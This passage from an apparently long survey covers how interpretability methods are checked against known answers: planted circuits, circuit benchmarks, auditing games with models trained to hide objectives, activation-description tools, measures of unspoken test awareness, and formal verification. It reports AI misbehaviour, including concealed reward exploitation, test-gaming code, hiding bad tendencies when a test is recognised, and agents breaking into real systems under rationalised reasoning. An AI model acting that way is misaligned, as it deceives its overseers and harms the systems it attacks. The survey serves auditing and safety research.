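1. An MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, so anyone can look up where a variable is stored and which component computes it.

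Compiled models are much tidier than real ones, so Lindner and colleagues used a trained matrix to compress the residual stream of some compiled models into fewer dimensions. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original stores a number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a quantity. Even this light training made the compiled program an unreliable guide to how the model worked.

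### Training a transformer to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted models that resemble trained ones but still have a known circuit. They point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 built from RASP programs and one from a simplified indirect-object circuit. They trained each from scratch to satisfy three conditions:

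- **Behaviour:** the transformer gives the correct answer.
- **Interchange:** the transformer matches the algorithm under interchange interventions on the circuit.
- **Strictness:** the answer stays correct when any component outside the circuit takes its value from another input.

The strictness condition was new. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and one component computes it correctly while two spare components add x and −x. The spare components cancel, so the model passes the first two tests. But patching only one spare component changes the output, so the planted circuit is not the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained without the strictness condition did have influential components outside the circuit.

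They trained their main 16 models until all three conditions held on every validation example. In one check, however, components outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation but some effect under zero ablation. The planted circuits may be slightly incomplete, or this may be another case of zero ablation putting a model into an unnatural state.

### How well discovery methods recover the planted circuit

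A discovery method gives every edge a score, and researchers compare the scores with the known circuit using a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the 16 main models, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by patching, did best overall. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it, while plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on manually found circuits had not separated these two methods, so tests with reliable known answers can show differences that those comparisons miss.

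Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used models with known circuits to train a graph neural network, which processes nodes and the connections between them, to recognise circuit edges. They then applied it to 16 other models. Its median AUROC was 0.946, with the middle half of cases between 0.841 and 0.980. A second method, which they fitted to each model separately without using the known circuits, reached 0.950, so learning from other models' circuits brought no clear advantage.

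These scores make the methods look more accurate than they are, because circuits are sparse. In a model with 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the circuit, a method with an AUROC of about 0.95 might find 45 of the 50 but also select 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the edges in its proposed circuit would be wrong.

Most of this work tests whether a method finds the right parts, but doesn't test explanations of what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, in which AI agents have to explain a circuit's components and how they connect.

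### When a faithfulness score prefers the wrong circuit

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually choose between circuits by faithfulness. They can test this method on models with planted circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the planted circuit in each of ten InterpBench models with other edges, keeping the circuit the same size. They checked whether faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, favoured whichever circuit gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

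The error rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. In one model, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the favoured circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average. Using activations from other prompts instead of zeros reduced that model's error rate to 1.1%. Across all ten models, the error rate with this method was between 0% and 9.3%, and when it favoured the worse circuit, the average gap in how often the two circuits matched the full model was below half a percentage point.

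That comparison somewhat favors resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. But resampling was unreliable for choosing between two altered circuits, picking the worse one in up to 16.3% of comparisons. Such choices are closer to those in ordinary research, where no candidate is exactly right. The researchers attribute the errors to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when everything around it is replaced. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices, though the researchers had picked those 100 cases for being persistent.

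### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Planted circuits are small, and researchers mostly want to know how methods perform on real language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that everyone could test methods on the same prompts, with the same corrupted versions and scoring. One track is for finding circuits, and the other is for finding variables inside activations.

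Both tracks use indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

In the circuit track, a method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. For each circuit C,

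f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. One score is the area under f across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The other is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. They reward different things. If a circuit leaves out heads that oppose the right answer, f might be 1.3. The first score then rises, while the second counts 0.3 as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

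Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that train a mask to decide which edges to keep did best. But for the four language models, the scores only compare a circuit's behaviour with the model's. The one entry with a known circuit is a small extra transformer, trained in the InterpBench manner on the indirect-object task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in the table, which compares this transformer with two ordinary models on the same task.

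| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance from Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

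Every method easily beats random scores in all three columns, but the columns rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients over inputs comes close to matching the ordinary models' behaviour but is the worst of the four at identifying the known circuit. The rankings differ partly because the distance scores all use matched prompts, which puts the mean-ablation method at a disadvantage. Results from a single small transformer also aren't enough to determine which ranking is right. Still, the table doesn't support treating a low distance as proof that a method found the right edges.

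The latest published standings come from a shared task that Arad and colleagues organised in 2025, and the leaderboard is still open. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. Both matched or beat the strongest earlier methods in many cases, but no method was best overall. For example, the second team's method had a distance of 0.01 (lower is better) on indirect-object sentences in Llama, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching had 0.09.

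### Finding variables inside an activation

In the variable track, a method proposes which features within an activation represent a variable, such as a city's country. Its score is the success rate of interchange interventions on those features. The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Raw dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features | Directions from distributed alignment search | Whole activation |
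|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 66% | 64% | 75% | 48% |
| City's country | 53% | 49% | 57% | 49% |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 63% | 51% | 77% | 44% |
| Carried 1 in addition | 33% | 32% | 31% | 29% |

The sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's raw dimensions, and did clearly worse on the multiple-choice variable. Distributed alignment search usually did best, but it has an advantage because it trains its directions on the variable being tested, while a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without reference to that variable. The comparison between sparse autoencoder features and raw dimensions is fair, since in both cases the method learns only which units to select.

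The right answer isn't known in this track either, because researchers proposed the variables. For example, people carry a 1 when they add, but Gemma may add some other way. The low scores in the last row could mean that every method failed to find the variable or that Gemma has no such variable.

High scores can be ambiguous too. In the shared task, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search and raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that such a flexible method might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen. A simpler, much less flexible version did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls.

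### Models trained to hide something

For safety, it matters more whether investigators can discover something about a model that nobody has told them. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to find out what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewards its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

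We can't tell from three successes out of four how much interpretability contributed. That would require running the same investigation with and without the interpretability tools, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, because it can start each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some versions learned from example conversations, and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and sometimes had one extra tool.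 It made 16 attempts per model and tool, ending each with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool did not look inside the model at all. It removed the chat format and had the target continue many varied pieces of text written by a second model, which raised success to 58.0%. The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

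| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Little change | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they made a difference in one case, where the target model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, but two tools that only used prompts found it in 15 of 16.

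The agent caused some of the failures. One target secretly wrote code that passed tests without solving the problem. The agent saw a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is also far from the strongest model now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to depend less on how a tool presents its results. These figures therefore measure how much one agent found with the tools, which may be much less than the activations could reveal.

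### How closely planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

The evidence that InterpBench models are realistic is limited. Their weights are distributed similarly to those of normally trained transformers, and they respond to ACDC's deletions more like those transformers than compiled models do. But each model performs only one simple task, so it has little need to pack many features into the same dimensions. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them.

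Redundancy and self-repair are among the main difficulties in interpreting real models such as GPT-2 small, but they are probably rare in models trained this way. The strictness condition penalises any outside component that affects the answer. The interchange condition penalises backups, because a backup that restored the original answer after a patch would make the model disagree with the algorithm.

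Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failing such a test is usually more informative than passing it, though not always. Gupta and colleagues suspect that plain attribution patching did badly partly because training to perfect accuracy left their models with very small gradients. Those small gradients would be a side effect of planting the circuit, and the method might do better on a model without them.

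Hidden behaviours raise a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations, so their target models may be easier to audit than one that developed an unwanted behaviour gradually during ordinary training. But explicit training against confession may make them harder to audit in some respects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will help find natural ones. AuditBench's results are a reason to take that warning seriously, because they differed greatly between training methods, and the same tools helped with one kind of planted behaviour and hindered with another.

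## Use in audits and incident investigations of deployed models

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can score an investigation by whether it finds that behaviour, but a company about to release a model doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. In 2026 Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine its Claude models before release and to investigate models that had attacked real systems during testing. These investigations had no known answers to compare the findings with, so the strength of each finding depends on how well it was independently checked.

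### Turning an activation into a description

One of these tools, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in ordinary prose, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

1. Take an activation h from the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually past the middle of the model.
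2. Insert h into the prompt of the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of one token's vector. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave Opus text and asked it which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer produces nonsense without this stage, but the summaries also pass on Opus's assumptions about what a model attends to.

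The score for a trained pair is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the loss doesn't measure truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Such a false detail can still help the reconstructor because it conveys the right theme. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not encode.

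The two copies could learn to pass information through the wording of the descriptions rather than their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. But the verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

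These checks all test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model was planning or suspecting need support from another method.

### Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. References to other foreign languages stayed close to zero. In the Russian transcript, references to Russian appeared even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

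The auditors suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They searched the training data and found matching examples. This is good corroboration, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

In the other case, the model ignored a tool's output. The auditors asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

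An attribution graph supported the part of this account about where the answer came from. A feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The graph gives much less support to the claim about deception, which still depends on interpreting the descriptions.

The researchers could also test a description by editing it. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's residual stream. For the carrot couplet from the earlier study of planning, they changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese* in the description. The model then ended its line with *mouse* or *house* only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6.

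A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the answer. A system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token made odd answers much more common, and a random edit had a smaller effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

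### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they might also detect this without writing it. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of its 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

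The table combines their figure for coding sessions with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

| Source of the responses | Share counted as test-aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

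The 4% comes from two sessions out of 50, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model registers that it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences could have been due to chance. The measure also rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.

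The rewritten prompts are better evidence than the steering experiment, which changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The steering result may therefore show mainly that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers inserted.

These percentages can't be read as the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be in a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, for instance, checking 50 per response would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The measure can also understate awareness that the model expresses in writing, as it did in a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, apparently because few of the sampled tokens were near the relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, and plan to include it in future pre-release audits.

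### Results on an auditing benchmark

The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use the tool to investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. That model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, secretly exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. It had learned about these flaws from a fictional academic paper. The agent succeeded if it found that the model knew its odd habits exploited the flaws.

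Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when using the descriptions, compared with less than 3% when using other tools, including sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder yielded features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that linked them. The descriptions helped agents identify the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

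The tool helped, but agents using it still failed at least 85% of the time. The outcome also depended on which layer they examined. Descriptions of a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional paper, they did well without the descriptions and gained nothing from them.

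### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of a cheaper tool that outputs a ranked list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it records how much each entry of the final residual stream changes when an entry of an earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens:

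J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ at or after t

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its final stream into logits, and norm is its usual rescaling step. Each word in the vocabulary also gets its own direction at each layer, and researchers can add, remove or exchange these directions.

Because the lens averages effects across prompts, the words it lists for a direction may not describe that direction's effect on a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction changes the logit of *fake* by 0.5 on one prompt, 0.3 on another and −0.2 on a third. The average is 0.2, so the lens associates the direction with *fake*, even though the push lowers that logit on the third prompt. Although the lens is built from causal effects, its reading on a new prompt is therefore a hypothesis to test by intervening, as a probe's reading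 is.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the words the lens picks out belong to a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can report and use in reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside it. They take the term from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness but make no claim about whether models have experiences.

| Claim about Claude models | What the researchers did | Type of evidence |
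|---|---|---|
| The workspace determines what a model reports | Asked it to think of a sport, then exchanged the *Soccer* and *Rugby* directions; it answered *Rugby* | Intervention |
| A model can hold a topic in mind during another task | Told it to think of citrus fruit while copying a sentence; *orange* topped the list | Reading, with changes to the instructions |
| A model can do arithmetic silently | Told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying; *nine* and then *seven* appeared | Reading |
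| Recognising a test can hide bad behaviour | Found *fake* and *fictional* during safety tests, then removed them; malicious tendencies appeared | Reading, then intervention |

The researchers acknowledge that the *Soccer* result follows partly from their method, because they chose each direction for its effect on the model's words. In a more demanding experiment, they split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. The captured part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. With both edits scaled to the same size, swapping the captured part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

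That is strong evidence about what a model reports, but the last row of the table matters more for auditing. If a model behaves worse once the signs of a test are removed from its activations, its good behaviour in the original test is less reassuring. This evidence is stronger if removing unrelated concepts leaves the behaviour unchanged, since any large edit can disrupt a model.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, reports several close similarities to the human workspace. It draws on exchanges with one of the study's authors during the work, so it is an expert reading of the results and not a replication.

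In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. In their evaluations it more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Filtering makes a list look cleaner whether or not it is more accurate, so the results on intermediate steps are the relevant evidence of improvement.

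### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. The investigators asked whether these statements matched the model's internal state.

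One investigation used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as *perhaps* scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched comparison. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 had descriptions indicating that something was real.

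Anthropic calls this weak evidence, with good reason. A description such as "a real checkout page loaded" may only reflect what was on the screen. It would also help to know how often the tool produces such descriptions in an exercise that really is simulated. In a further test, 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" could just be summarising its text.

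The investigators also compared answers from a second model, an unreleased research system. They found signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on with its task. They found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison group consisted only of the 15 other answers to the same question, it would show no signs of rationalising about half the time by chance, even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

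Behavioural experiments gave clearer results. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran one decision with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the share of runs rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

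Anthropic withdrew its earlier statement that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and has added tests for both to its pre-release checks. The activation evidence supports this explanation, but the company says it trusts the models' written reasoning and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic would probably have reached much the same conclusions without the interpretability tools.

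### An investigation without access to activations

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Neither source contains activations, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

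Those records were enough to establish what the agents did, in what order, and how they worked together. Most of the questions METR had agreed to answer were of this kind. One was about the agents' reasoning, and METR relied on what the agents had written to answer it. If the written reasoning left something out, as Anthropic suspects of Mythos 5, experiments on the model would have been the natural way to find out. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

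### System cards and outside scrutiny

Developers publish much of their testing in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to pick out the features that mattered for a behaviour. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", which have the same weaknesses as all feature labels, and a gradient only approximates the effect of an intervention.

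In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". The card's alignment summary drew on interpretability analyses and behavioural tests, and did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions. In September the company wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tested an exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. Auditors usually apply interpretability tools to existing transcripts, so the tools were unlikely to make up for the missing test.

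Outsiders can test these methods on open models, but they can't repeat the findings about Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5, because those models' weights are private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try the Jacobian lens on open models through Neuronpedia. Anthropic also selected the published cases, so they can't show how often the descriptions mislead an auditor or fail to help.

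Outside reviews have so far relied mostly on documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the June card was, without testing the models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material from the company. Such reviews can find gaps in an argument, but the developer still runs the experiments on its own product and has a commercial interest in the result.

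Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four Claude incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic promised wide-ranging access, including transcripts and conversations with employees, but its announcement does not mention weights or activations.

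## Why this is not yet a general-purpose verifier

An audit that finds no problems doesn't prove that none exist, as the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises showed. A verifier would give a stronger guarantee by soundly establishing whether a model has a stated property on every input in a stated range.

### What a verifier has to deliver

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the usual formal version. The user supplies a network f, a condition ψ_in that picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition ψ_out that describes unsafe outputs. The verifier returns

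No, if some input x satisfies ψ_in and its output f(x) satisfies ψ_out

Yes, otherwise

A verification tool is sound if its Yes answers are never wrong. A sound tool may still fail to reach a verdict, because many tools save time by computing outer bounds on a network's output instead of its exact range. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x lies between 0 and 2. The value of y never exceeds 1. A tool that bounds each term separately finds that the first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so it can prove that y ≤ 2 but not that y ≤ 1.5, which is also true.

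None of this requires an explanation of the network. Running a model on every possible input is a form of verification, and it treats the model as a black box. Interpretability would help if it made the check much shorter, or if the property concerned the model's internal states. On its own, each kind of interpretability evidence lacks something a verifier needs:

| Evidence | Property | Inputs covered | What is missing |
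|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one component | Precise, such as a logit difference | The pairs of prompts tested | Other prompts and other components |
| A faithful circuit | Precise: agreement with the full model | An average over one family of prompts | The worst case, and whether the model's own behaviour is acceptable |
| An attribution graph | Precise: influence on one output | One prompt | Other prompts, and whatever the error terms contain |
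| A written description of an activation | Loose, such as "aware of being tested" | The tokens sampled | A definition of the property and a known error rate |

### What a clean test record allows

Testing more prompts helps less than one might expect. If a model fails independently on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

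p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled a billion requests would fail 300,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts. People who write jailbreaks choose prompts that work, so a random sample of prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic's measurements of test awareness suggest that even ordinary use can differ from testing in a way that matters.

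### Certifying an average over interventions

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies similar statistics to an average score over a declared set of inputs and interventions. Its confidence interval stays valid even if the researcher watches the results arrive and stops once they look good, which would invalidate an ordinary one. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still refers to the declared set.

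One experiment tested a simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified version kept the 256 of 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. Each test replaced some of these units' activations in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks still chose the same digit. With a 10% chance of replacing each unit, the networks agreed about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify average agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to about 69%, so the 90% level could not be certified. The simplified network was the same in both cases, so a certificate means little unless it specifies the interventions it covers.

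A certified average also doesn't guarantee success on every input. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 357 tests certified that restoring a set of 13 heads recovered at least 95% of the clean behaviour on average. Because no single score can exceed 1, an average of 0.95 allows total failure on up to 5% of prompts. Restoring only the three name-mover heads was certified to recover at least 90% on average after 110 tests, although those heads rely on earlier ones to direct their attention. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can reliably estimate a chosen quantity but can't establish that the quantity captures the model's mechanism.

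### Shortening a proof by understanding the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) came closer to verification in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they used a model's mechanism to prove a fact about its accuracy on all inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

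The models had learned a simple method in which the head copies whatever number it attends to, and gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by 1. On the input 12, 40, 7, 25, it attends to 40 about 100 million times as strongly as to 25, so the model outputs 40.

The most obvious proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so mixing several smaller numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks sequences that combine 40 and 25 with either 12 or 7. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. There are at most 64³ such triples, or about 262,000.

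Even shorter proofs work with pairs of numbers, using the finding that attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Check pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

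Checking triples takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because a proof in effect sets every part of the model it leaves unexplained to its most harmful value.

The refinement in the last row shows how understanding improves a guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of f = y and g = −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is either −1 or 1. The sum is always z, so its minimum is −1. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 for f and −11 for g, a total of −11, because y is set to 0 in f and 10 in g. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can first move −y, the average of g over z, from g to f. The parts are then 0 and z, and their separate minimums add up to the exact answer, −1. Without this step, the guarantee for the tiny transformers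 was half as high.

The guarantee also depended on how accurate the understanding was. Among proofs of the same kind and length, it tended to be higher for models whose attention more closely matched the simple pattern the proof assumed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, since a better explanation should give a higher guarantee, a shorter proof or both.

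### How small errors ruin a guarantee

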